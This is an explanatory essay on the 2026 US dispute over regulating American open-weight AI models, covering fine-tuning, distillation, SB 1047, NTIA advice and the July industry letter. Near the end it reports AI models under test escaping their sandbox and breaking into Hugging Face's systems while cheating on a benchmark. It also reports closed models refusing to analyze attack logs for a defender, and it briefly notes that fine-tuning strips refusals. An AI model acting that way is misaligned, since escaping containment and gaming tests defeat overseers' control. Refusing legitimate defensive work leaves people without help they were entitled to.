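# How AI Companies Disagree About Regulating American Open-Weight Models

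## What is an open-weight model, and what can a regulator do about one?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that anyone can download, run and modify. Its weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine what it does. Meta, Nvidia, Amazon and a number of smaller American companies publish models this way. Anthropic keeps its models behind a paid service, and OpenAI and Google do both. In the summer of 2026, these companies argued publicly over how strictly the US government should regulate the publishers. Proposals ranged from public funding for open models to a government power to stop a release. Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that open weights carry risks. According to the essay *Responsibility follows control*, the disagreement is over when those risks justify restricting a release, and whether restrictions would make people safer or mainly concentrate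 power in the largest laboratories.

### Weights, and where they sit

A language model is a very large calculation. It takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds them using its weights, layer after layer, and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly, over trillions of tokens of example text, until the model predicts well. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) compares the weights to dials. When training ends, the developer can save the weights in a set of files.

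The files are large but otherwise ordinary. Ergo, which Amazon released on December 1, 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights. The most precise version takes up 2.22 terabytes, about two bytes per weight, and a more coarsely rounded version takes up 626 gigabytes, according to TrustList's directory entry *Ergo*. Running such a model doesn't always require a data center. Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion weights, fits on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, as Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) explains.

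The weights of a closed model stay on machines that its owner controls. When a customer sends a prompt to Anthropic's Claude, Anthropic's system computes the answer and sends it back. Anthropic can therefore screen the prompt, close the customer's account, or swap in a corrected model overnight. Someone who has downloaded Ergo runs it on their own hardware, so Amazon never sees the prompts.

Many people who use open-weight models never download them. Hosting companies such as Together AI and Fireworks run Muse Spark Open on their servers and sell access to it. A host can monitor its customers and refuse them service, much as Anthropic can, but a customer refused by one host can try another or download the model. Hosts still matter to a regulator because it can locate them, unlike anonymous downloaders.

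### Open-weight and open-source

Many people call any model they can download "open-source", but the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, uses the term more narrowly. It holds that weights alone fall short because they come without the training code and data. It wants developers to release the full dataset where the law allows, and a detailed account of it otherwise. The security technologist Schneier (2024) objected in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that this standard lets developers keep their training data secret, even though a neural network's training data is in effect its source code.

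Muse Spark Open is an open-weight model but not an open-source one. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) describes Meta's licence for it. Products built on the model must display the words "Built with Muse". A company with total revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate agreement before it deploys the model in a product. Users must accept a policy on permitted uses, which by itself rules out the open-source label. The terms also cover the model's outputs and any models derived from it. OLMo, from the Seattle non-profit Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), is an open-source model. AgentWiki's *Open weights vs open source* lists it as the example of a release with weights, code, data and an unrestricted licence.

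Models like OLMo are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe the Open Source Initiative asks for. A legal clause that favored "open-source AI" would therefore, if read strictly, leave out Meta's and Amazon's models and most of the others in dispute.

### What changes once the weights are public

The two camps agree that nobody can recall the copies of a released model. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July letter from companies opposing premature restrictions, accepts that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, wrote the same month that released weights cannot be withdrawn. If a laboratory learns that its closed model gives useful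 help with a weapon, it can correct the model for every user at once. The publisher of an open-weight model can release a better version and urge people to switch, but the old files will still work.

Releasing the weights also ends monitoring, at least by the publisher. A closed provider can look for a customer who sends a thousand suspicious prompts, or for the same attack coming from many accounts. The publisher of an open-weight model sees download counts and perhaps whatever its hosting partners choose to share.

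Releasing a model's weights also removes some of its safeguards. A closed service usually combines refusals that the model learned in training with separate filters that check inputs and outputs. The filters are not part of the weights, so a downloader gets a model without them. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for this reason, and the model card that Lambert quotes recommends that deployers add their own guardrails. The learned refusals do come with the download, but users can alter them because they are part of the weights.

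People usually alter an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further to change its behavior. The user collects examples of the behavior they want, often a few thousand, and runs the same training procedure that produced the model. Because the model already handles language well, this takes a tiny fraction of the original computing. Most fine-tuning is harmless and useful. A hospital, for example, might train a model on its own style of discharge letter. The startup Thinking Machines Lab sells a platform for fine-tuning, and its *Inkling* (2026) says it published its first model so that people could "make it their own". But refusals are also learned behavior, so a user can gradually remove them by training the model on examples of compliance. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of open-weight practice and regulation in several jurisdictions, lists both fine-tuning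 and jailbreaking (using prompts that trick a model into answering) as ways around built-in safeguards. Jailbreaks also work on closed models, but the owner of a closed model has a chance to notice them.

The same access makes open weights valuable. A researcher can look inside the model, or keep one version fixed for years so that others can repeat an experiment. A bank can use the model without sending client data to anyone. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* stresses harnesses, the software that fits a model to a particular job. It argues that anyone can build one for an open model, while the owner of a closed model will build only so many. Amodei himself calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". A licence may permit the bank's use and forbid removing the model's refusals, but nothing in the files enforces those terms.

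Distillation, which people often confuse with fine-tuning, means training one model on another model's outputs. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains a second model to produce similar ones. Laboratories often do this with their own models to get a small, cheap version of a large one. Distillation requires only the answers, not the weights, so a developer with an ordinary account can also distill a closed model unless its owner catches them. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of using distillation to train its open-weight model Kimi K3. SiliconANGLE links the accusation to Anthropic's fears that foreign developers had copied its best models this way. Amodei and the letter's signatories both want targeted legal remedies for illicit distillation.

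### The American publishers

By December 2026 the main American sources of open-weight models were these:

- Meta released Muse Spark Open on October 15 and called it the most capable US open-weight model to date.
- Amazon followed on December 1 with Ergo, its first.
- Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, publishes the Nemotron models.
- OpenAI published two gpt-oss models in August 2025, while its main products stay closed.
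- Google offers Gemma, a family of smaller models, beside its closed Gemini.
- Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, with 975 billion weights, in July.
- Reflection AI, another startup, released its first model, Beam, on October 16.
- Arcee AI, a smaller startup, publishes the Trinity models.
- Ai2 publishes OLMo, with its data and code.

These models differ widely in what they can do. Amazon (2026) compared several of them on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. Ergo solved 74.2% of the tasks, Muse Spark Open 56.6%, Beam 42.0% and Nemotron 3 Ultra 3.7%. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3%, slightly below Ergo, but it led Ergo by 61.2% to 21.3% on a test of scientific work. Amazon chose the tests and ran most of them, so the exact ranking may be unreliable, but that doesn't explain such a wide spread. Much of the argument concerns thresholds because a rule covering all open-weight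 models would treat Ergo and Nemotron 3 Ultra alike.

### Six steps of regulatory pressure

The options open to a government fall into a rough order, from help to prohibition.

| Step | Who must act | When | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public support | The government, which pays for computing, datasets or testing tools | Mostly before and during training | Applications, and any conditions attached to the money |
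| 2. Exemption | Lawmakers, who spare some developers a general duty | When they write the law | Proof that the developer qualifies |
| 3. Disclosure duties | The developer, which publishes or files safety plans, test results or incident reports | At release and afterwards | Staff time, and liability for false statements |
| 4. Mandatory testing above a threshold | The developer, sometimes with outside or government testers | Before release | Specialists, computing and delay |
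| 5. Power to block a release | A public body, which rules on the evidence while the developer waits | Between testing and release | Delay and uncertainty; after a refusal, the open release itself |
| 6. Licensing or a ban on the category | Every developer in the category, which must get permission or refrain | Before release, possibly before training | Fees and lawyers under licensing; the whole open-weight business under a ban |

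Lawmakers can exempt models from regulation on two grounds. They can exempt models below some level of capability, whether open or closed. Amodei welcomes proposals of this sort, which would exempt startups and academic groups entirely. Lawmakers could instead exempt open-weight models because they are open, however capable they are. A small model from Ai2 would be exempt on either ground, but Ergo might be exempt only on the second.

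Disclosure rules do not prevent a developer from releasing a model, but they assume that the developer has the information to disclose. Publishers of open-weight models know as much as anyone about how they trained and tested a model, but very little about what people do with it afterwards. A duty to report serious misuse, which is easy enough to write for a closed service, would require these publishers to report events they have no means of seeing.

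With mandatory testing the threshold does most of the work. A capability threshold aims at the right thing, but somebody has to run at least a quick test to find out whether the duty to test applies. A compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the duty begins, is something a developer can work out before training starts. The usual rule of thumb is

training computation ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens,

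where the active weights are those the model uses for any one token. Inkling has 41 billion active weights and its makers trained it on 45 trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. A threshold of 10²⁵, the figure in the European Union's AI Act, would just catch it. One of 10²⁶, the figure in California's law on frontier models (those at or near the best capability of their time), would miss it by a factor of nine. The weakness of the measure is that computation tracks capability only loosely. Distillation widens the gap, since it yields a stronger model for the same computing, and a developer could stay under the line by learning from a model that was far above it.

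Testing an open-weight model also takes more work than testing a closed one, because a serious test has to include altered versions. Users can fine-tune the refusals away, so testing only the released version gives little indication of what a determined person could get out of the model.

The effect of mandatory testing depends on what happens when a model fails. If the developer only has to record the result, the rule is close to a disclosure requirement, with testing added. If a failed model can't be released, the government has the power to block releases, even if the statute doesn't call it that. In his July statement, Amodei asks for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models but doesn't specify what should follow a failure, so it is unclear whether his proposal is closer to disclosure or to a power to block.

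A regulator's power to block an open-weight model works best before the weights are uploaded. After that, an order can reach only the places where people find and run the model. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that this would still matter, because users have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a US ban can reach all of these. That seems right for ordinary business users. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, notes that Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models and that Nvidia bought it in September for nearly $13 billion, so a large American company would be responsible for taking a model down. The argument is weaker for people who already have the files, particularly now that a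 model the size of Muse Spark Open can run on two desktop machines without a cloud company.

Licensing can be milder than the word suggests. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* raises the possibility that some future weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes, as with restricted medical databases. This would preserve some access, but the models would no longer be open-weight in the ordinary sense. Few of the companies support an outright ban on open-weight models. Critics accused Amodei of wanting one, but he says Anthropic has never advocated it.

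Real proposals combine these steps. *Beyond the Binary* recommends tiers of openness based on a risk assessment. A single law could also exempt small models, require paperwork for mid-sized ones, and block the release of the most capable until they pass a test. Two companies that both say they favor "testing" may therefore want quite different laws.

### American publishers and Chinese models

The scale applies to rules on American companies that publish weights. Rules on Americans who use Chinese models are a separate matter, with different targets and tools, though public debate often conflates the two.

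A rule on domestic publishers applies to whoever trains and uploads the model. Washington can't enforce such a rule against Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026 (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). It can use trade law and foreign policy, but only to act on people within its reach, such as American businesses that run the model and cloud companies that host it. SiliconANGLE reports that the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, its register of restricted foreign organizations, which would in effect have barred American companies from using their models without a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* on July 24 that some Chinese companies would almost certainly be added to the list, and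 that Beijing was considering export limits of its own. According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September.

The July 2026 letter merges the two subjects. It has the same date as Uren's article, and Amodei describes it as a response to reports of a ban on Chinese models, but it never mentions China. Its request that policymakers avoid premature restrictions on "open models" covers Kimi K3 and Ergo equally.

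A company can oppose banning Chinese models and still support rules for American ones. Amodei opposes a ban on American use of Chinese models, arguing that people planning an attack are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses, but he supports mandatory testing for both American and foreign models. Brookings also opposes the ban because it expects bans to weaken the incentive to innovate and to invite retaliation. Neither argument against a ban settles what an American publisher should have to do before a release. An American publisher could gain from the reverse of Amodei's position, a ban without mandatory testing, because it would remove the publisher's cheapest competitors while leaving its own releases free of any duty. Some companies would face both kinds of rule. For example, a California startup that fine-tunes Kimi K3 and publishes the result is an American publisher, but its model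 is based on weights from Beijing.

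## How did American open models become a question for regulators?

The federal government first took up the question with American models in mind. In October 2023, when Meta's Llama was the best-known family of open-weight models, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce agency that advises the president on communications policy, did the study. It asked for public comments in February 2024, received 332, and published its report that July.

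### The first federal answer

In its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), NTIA found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It therefore advised the government to monitor the risks, prepare to act on them, and leave developers free to publish model weights in the meantime. NTIA's *Recommendations* added that a ban would make it harder to gather the evidence for a better decision later.

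NTIA counted only marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing technology, including closed models, makes possible. If people could learn a dangerous procedure from an open-weight model but could learn it equally well from a closed model or a textbook, releasing the open-weight model adds little risk by this measure.

The agency also proposed tracking what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining a new capability and an open-weight model matching it. Since nobody can recall released weights, restrictions work best before the runway ends. Suppose a closed model gains the ability to break into well-defended networks, and open-weight models usually trail by a year. The government then has roughly a year to warn the network operators or decide to prohibit publishing such weights. NTIA wanted officials to test the leading closed models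 to forecast what open ones would soon do. It also wanted them to choose an indicator, a threshold and a set of responses for each risk in advance.

NTIA also wanted the government to define a class of models that should be tested before anyone published their weights, so its advice was not an endorsement of open release. Its list of possible later responses ranged from hosted access without a download, through licensing, to a complete ban on distribution. It thought these measures would burden open developers heavily and should require significant evidence of risk, but it deliberately kept them available.

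NTIA admitted a practical weakness in the plan, which was that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks. Size was also a poor guide to which models deserved attention. Meta's Llama 3 8B was too small to meet the executive order's definition of a worrying model, but on a number of tests it beat the much larger Llama 2 70B, which did meet the definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025. NTIA's finding about the evidence describes the models of mid-2024, so it now gives neither side much support.

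### SB 1047 and the first split in the industry

In February 2024, before NTIA had reported its findings, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. It led to the first big public fight between AI companies over a law that would bind publishers of open weights.

The final text of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. No open-weight model of the time came close, so the argument was about Meta's next generation of models. Meta's largest model then, Llama 3.1 405B, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 38% of the computing threshold, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*.

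Before training a covered model, the developer had to secure it against theft, build the means to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included tests. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million of damage. The bill forbade the release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

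The developer made the judgment itself, without needing an agency's approval, and hired an outside auditor every year. The state attorney general could sue if the developer got things wrong. The penalty could be up to 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and up to 30% for a later one. For a model whose training computation cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million, plus damages.

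#### Why open developers objected

These duties also extended to "covered model derivatives", which included copies that other people had modified. This was the main difficulty for Meta, which can't stop a stranger from training the refusals out of a downloaded model. According to a summary by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of the bill counted a dangerous capability even if it appeared only after fine-tuning. Understanding AI concluded that the only safe way for a company in Meta's position to comply might be not to publish its model. It was also unclear whether Meta could defend itself by citing the model's benefits elsewhere, such as finding security holes before attackers did, and a careful lawyer would probably have advised the company not to rely on that defense.

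The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, accepted this consequence. He argued that if the bill stopped a release, somebody ought to have stopped it. His argument makes sense if a cheaply modified copy could help kill thousands of people, because the publisher's lack of control is then a reason not to publish. It is much weaker for ordinary risks. Understanding AI compared the bill to a rule requiring truck makers to certify that nobody will turn a truck into a bomb. No manufacturer could meet such a rule, and few people would give up trucks to satisfy it. The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the next models would be, which the wording of a statute could not settle.

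Meta couldn't have used its licence to shift this liability to its models' users either, because the California bill included a provision voiding any such contract term.

Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, wrote to Wiener in June that the bill set "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and demanded compliance with standards that did not exist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. In August, Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, sent a letter raising concerns on behalf of open-source developers (Mozilla, 2024).

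The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which invests in open-source AI companies, sent Wiener the most detailed criticism of the draft. The firm read it as requiring a developer to be able to shut down every covered model, including copies outside the developer's control, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. Wiener had said the duty applied only to models a developer controlled, and the final text says so explicitly.

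Some of the firm's other arguments were poor. It warned that the $100 million threshold would cover startups because many had raised more than that from investors, but the threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model. It also listed three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ operations as evidence of the bill's reach. That lower threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and none of the three was made that way.

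#### What the amendments changed

Wiener narrowed the bill several times. The version the state Senate passed in May, by 32 votes to 1, also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. He dropped that clause in the Assembly and added the $100 million minimum. On August 15 he made a larger set of changes, which Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

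| Provision | Before August 15 | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning that makes someone a developer with duties of their own | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, costing more than $10 million |
| Standard the developer must meet | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
| Compliance statement | Signed under penalty of perjury | No perjury penalty |
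| Civil penalties | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Court orders | Full shutdown or deletion named as remedies | Ordinary injunctions |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, under a nine-member board |

The $10 million floor was the main concession to open-source developers, but it would have had no effect at first. At 2024 prices, 10²⁶ operations cost about $100 million, so 3 × 10²⁵ cost about $30 million, which was above the floor. The floor was meant to protect developers in later years, when computing would be cheaper or the state might lower the threshold for operations.

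The bill also protected the users of open weights more than their publishers. A startup that spent $50,000 adapting a Meta model would have had no duties under the bill, and neither would someone who spent the same amount removing the model's refusals, so any responsibility under the bill stayed with Meta. The final wording is muddled, because its definition of a derivative includes copies fine-tuned below the threshold at a cost *above* $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out the cheap modifications that people were arguing about. But developers would still have had to explain how their tests dealt with later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

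Another change was more useful to a publisher. Calvin explained that the original developer would not be liable if a criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The bill also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion resembled NTIA's marginal-risk test but was stricter, because "elsewhere" did not include other covered models, so Meta could not have excused a release by showing that OpenAI's model gave the same answer.

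Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, still opposed the bill after it was amended. He told the *Los Angeles Times* that the changes appeased a couple of leading AI companies but did little for universities and open-source developers ("This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears," 2024).

#### Where the companies stood

Developers of both open and closed models raised concerns about the bill. Meta opposed it, and its policy manager told Los Angeles Times editors that the company was particularly worried about open-source innovation. ThePrint reported that Google, whose main models were closed, also wrote to Wiener with concerns.

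OpenAI (2024) also opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should handle national security risks and that a patchwork of state laws would slow the industry. It mentioned open models in one sentence of its letter, describing them as a matter of trade-offs that federal authorities were best placed to manage. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His description is fair, since the letter is almost entirely about who should regulate.

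Anthropic had asked for amendments in July, chiefly so that the bill would punish companies for catastrophes and not for breaches that had yet to hurt anyone. After getting many of them, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Dario Amodei, who signed the letter, called the burden feasible "for companies like ours". He did not discuss how the bill would affect companies that publish their weights, although Meta had been complaining about that for two months.

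Fortune (2024) reported that Elon Musk supported the bill, though he called the decision "a tough call." His company xAI had published a model's weights that March, so not everyone who published weights opposed the bill.

Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, soon cited the NTIA report's advice to monitor open models in a letter to Wiener that the House Science Committee Democrats published. She and seven other California House members then urged Newsom to veto the bill.

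#### The veto

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Open developers had wanted a veto, but Newsom's (2024) message did not give their reason for one and never mentioned open models. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions.

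A law based on Newsom's reasoning could cover models that cost far less than $100 million to train, including ones from startups and universities that SB 1047 would have left alone. Newsom also rejected OpenAI's main argument, that California had no business regulating national security risks from AI. He wanted a law based on better evidence, and California enacted its current law on frontier models a year later.

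### Federal support in 2025

By the middle of 2025, the federal government had moved from watching open models to promoting them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open-source and open-weight AI. It left the choice between an open and a closed release to the developer, but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. Its proposals included easier access to computing for startups and academics, and work by NTIA to get small and medium-sized businesses to adopt the models. Almost all of this is public support, the first step of the scale.

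The reasons for supporting open models had also changed. NTIA had let open releases continue because it lacked evidence of harm. The Action Plan treated open models as an instrument of foreign policy, since they might become the standard for business and research around the world, and the administration wanted that standard to be American. The same plan told the Commerce Department to study Chinese models for signs of censorship and Communist Party talking points. Because this support depended on who made the model, it offered nothing to Chinese publishers and little to American ones that built on Chinese weights.

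### Commerce restricts two closed models

The federal government's first forceful intervention against an American model release, in June 2026, involved closed models. In April, Anthropic had given a group of companies and agencies access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, so that they could repair their systems first. On June 12, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that barred non-US nationals from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a related model. The ban also covered foreign employees of American companies, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The day after the directive, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone.

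The government then eased its restrictions in stages. On June 26 Anthropic said it could release Mythos 5 to a few trusted American companies and agencies. On June 30 Commerce lifted the directive, and by July 1 Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide. OpenAI, meanwhile, was limiting its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. An executive order on June 2 had asked companies only for voluntary testing before release. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, called the result a licensing regime that officials denied having, with rules they seemed to make up as they went along.

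Publishers of open weights had reason to pay attention. NTIA had suggested in 2024 that existing export law might let the government restrict model weights, and Commerce had now used export controls on two models, which were offline a day later. Anthropic could comply because it controlled the accounts. A company about to post its weights on a public website has no practical way to limit downloads to US nationals, so the same directive would amount to a ban on the release. If the weights were already public, the company would be unable to suspend access to them.

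The episode also made open models more attractive to customers. Companies that had built products on Fable had just lost access to it overnight, and Kahn reported that many more American businesses were now talking about open models as a fallback. A downloaded model keeps working whatever its maker or the Commerce Department does next. But the most capable open models were Chinese. Adopting one could hurt a business's reputation, and Washington might cut off access to that model too.

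By then NTIA looked to have little time left. At the end of June, a cybersecurity firm claimed that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had matched Mythos. Kahn thought the claim was overstated. GLM-5.2 could spot many of the same software flaws, but so could several other public models, and nothing indicated that it could chain flaws into a working attack on its own, the ability that set Mythos apart. Still, he expected some open model to do this within months.

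### Kimi K3 and the talk of restrictions

On July 16, Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which ranked among the most capable models from any country. It released the weights on July 27. Between those dates, Washington argued over what to do about Chinese open-weight models, and Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling an American model, according to *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

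Such a charge is hard to judge from the finished model. A model can sound like Anthropic's Claude because its developer collected Claude's answers on purpose, or because the web is now full of text that Claude wrote. Account records showing who sent the questions would be better evidence, and the American laboratory holds those. Even if the charge were proven, it would still be unclear how much of K3's ability came from copying and how much from Moonshot's own work.

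Officials' ideas for a response included sanctioning Chinese companies and adding them to the Entity List. But Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, described growing speculation in Washington about restricting open AI models in general, both to reduce security risks and to slow the spread of Chinese models.

### Why American publishers were alarmed

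American publishers did not welcome a ban on their strongest rivals, partly because only half of the case against Kimi K3 was about China. Fears of censorship or of dependence on a rival power apply to Moonshot and not to Meta, but the security argument applies to both. Kahn made it without mentioning any country, arguing that anyone with a model's weights can find a way past its safeguards. If the government banned Kimi K3 on those grounds, it would have trouble explaining why an equally capable American model should stay on the same website.

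Enforcing restrictions on Chinese models could also affect American ones, because most people get Chinese weights from platforms and cloud companies that distribute both. In 2024, NTIA listed the option of ordering such platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites. A platform under that order would have to tell permitted models from forbidden ones, including thousands of fine-tuned versions of mixed origin, and could delay an American developer's release while it checked where the weights came from.

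Distillation raised a similar worry, because a rule prompted by anger at Moonshot might not distinguish between copying a competitor's product and American developers distilling their own models. Lichtenberg reported that the companies behind the July letter defended the technique as long-standing and legitimate.

None of this shows that the administration was about to restrict American open-weight models. The measures officials had named were aimed at foreign companies, and the Action Plan still favored open releases at home. But the June directive had come ten days after an order that promised a voluntary system, so publishers had little reason to trust that a policy would last or that they would be warned before it changed. On July 24, three days before Moonshot posted K3's weights, about 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed the letter against premature restrictions,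 but OpenAI and Anthropic did not.

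## What do Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and their allies ask for?

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and their allies ask the federal government to help pay for open models and to hold off on restricting them. They make their case jointly in a letter of July 24, 2026, which Microsoft and 24 other companies and organizations launched. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with shepherding it. Most of the letter's three pages argue that open weights are good for the country, and the requests to government take up little more than a paragraph.

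### From 25 signatories to more than 270

The first signatories included Nvidia, IBM and Dell, the model publishers Meta, Reflection AI and Arcee AI, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and Hugging Face. None of them sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, but companies that did began signing almost immediately. Lichtenberg found OpenAI missing from the list early on the afternoon of July 24, but Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) listed it among 32 signatories that day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had backed the effort on X before the company signed, HotHardware reported. Google joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

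Willison put the number of signatories at 235 on August 2, and Microsoft, which publishes the list, announced more than 270 the next day. Amazon, AMD, Intel and SpaceX had joined by then. Many of the newcomers, such as Spotify, Uber, DoorDash and Comcast, are better known for using AI than for making it. Several are foreign, including SAP, Siemens and Nokia, although the letter is about American leadership.

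Anthropic was still missing from the list in September. Amodei said he was more concerned about chip exports, distillation by Chinese companies and safety testing (Fortune, 2026). Thinking Machines Lab and Ai2, two American publishers of open weights, are also missing. A missing name doesn't necessarily mean disagreement. Thinking Machines, for example, joined a related alliance that Nvidia launched three days after the letter.

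The text stayed the same as more companies signed it, so those that joined in August endorsed wording that was already set. The 270 names are therefore good evidence that American businesses like having open models available, but much weaker evidence of what those companies think about any particular rule.

### Access and cost

The first economic argument is about price. A startup or a university can build on an open-weight model without training its own, and it can reserve the most expensive models for the hardest work. Suppose a company pays $10 for a batch of tasks on a frontier model and $1 on a small open one. If nine batches in ten are routine, moving those to the small model cuts the average cost from $10 to $1.90. Greenberg reports in *Tech CEOs Defend Open-Weight AI Models to Lawmakers* that leaders at Microsoft and Palantir also argue that open models can help control AI costs.

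This saving depends on the small model being good enough and on the price gap. It doesn't strictly depend on open weights, because an equally cheap closed model would save as much.

A bigger problem with the letter's cost argument is that it is a fairly weak reason not to test a model like Ergo, though it is a good reason not to require a license for every open-weight model. The models that do routine work are mostly small, and a duty to test the most capable models would not apply to them. The letter itself recommends "efficient, specialized models" for everything except "genuine frontier problems". A rule on large models could still affect small ones indirectly, because developers often make a small model by distilling a large one. If fewer large models are open, developers have fewer they can distill without a competitor's permission.

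### Competition

Open weights create competition among hosts, whereas the owner of a closed model decides who may sell it and on what terms. Together AI and Fireworks, both signatories, each sell access to Muse Spark Open, so a customer who dislikes one company's price can switch to the other and keep the same model. The signatories expect similar competition in chips, cloud services and applications.

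How far this goes depends partly on the licence. Meta requires large companies to make a separate agreement with it, which gives it some say over who competes. It would not have that say under an unrestricted licence.

The claim that open weights also create rivalry among model developers is weaker. Downloading a model doesn't give anyone the money to train the next one. If Meta and Amazon stopped publishing, their existing models would still work but gradually fall behind, and few of the other signatories could afford to train replacements. Competition at the frontier therefore depends on a few rich companies continuing to give away expensive models. A costly rule might lead one of them to stop, which is probably the best economic reason for caution. But the letter contains no estimate of what compliance would cost or how much a publisher would tolerate.

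### Customer control

The signatories want customers to control their own data and own what they build, instead of depending on one supplier. The suspension of Fable 5 in June showed the value of that independence. Willison thought the suspension also made it reasonable to fear restrictions on open models.

Full control requires suitable hardware and people who can run it. A customer who rents an open-weight model from a host can switch to another host, but its data still pass through someone else's servers.

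Once a model's weights are public, suppliers can't cut off criminals any more than they can cut off a bank, and a government can't limit this kind of control to good customers. The argument for it is therefore only as strong as the case that the model is safe to publish.

### Defense against cyberattack

The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", mainly the loss of control over released and modified copies. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need similarly capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks.

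Their favorite example became an incident that July. OpenAI models being tested escaped from their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems through a previously unknown flaw. The models were trying to cheat on a benchmark, Axios reported. Hugging Face asked commercial closed models to analyze the attack logs, but those models refused on security grounds. It then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines to review more than 17,000 actions, and contained the intrusion, according to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*.

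This shows that a defender can need a capable model that no provider can switch off, but it doesn't show that everyone else should be able to download the same model. A closed provider could verify defenders and relax its refusals for them, much as Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Mythos. The signatories' argument holds only if such programs are too slow or too narrow in practice, as they evidently were for Hugging Face in July.

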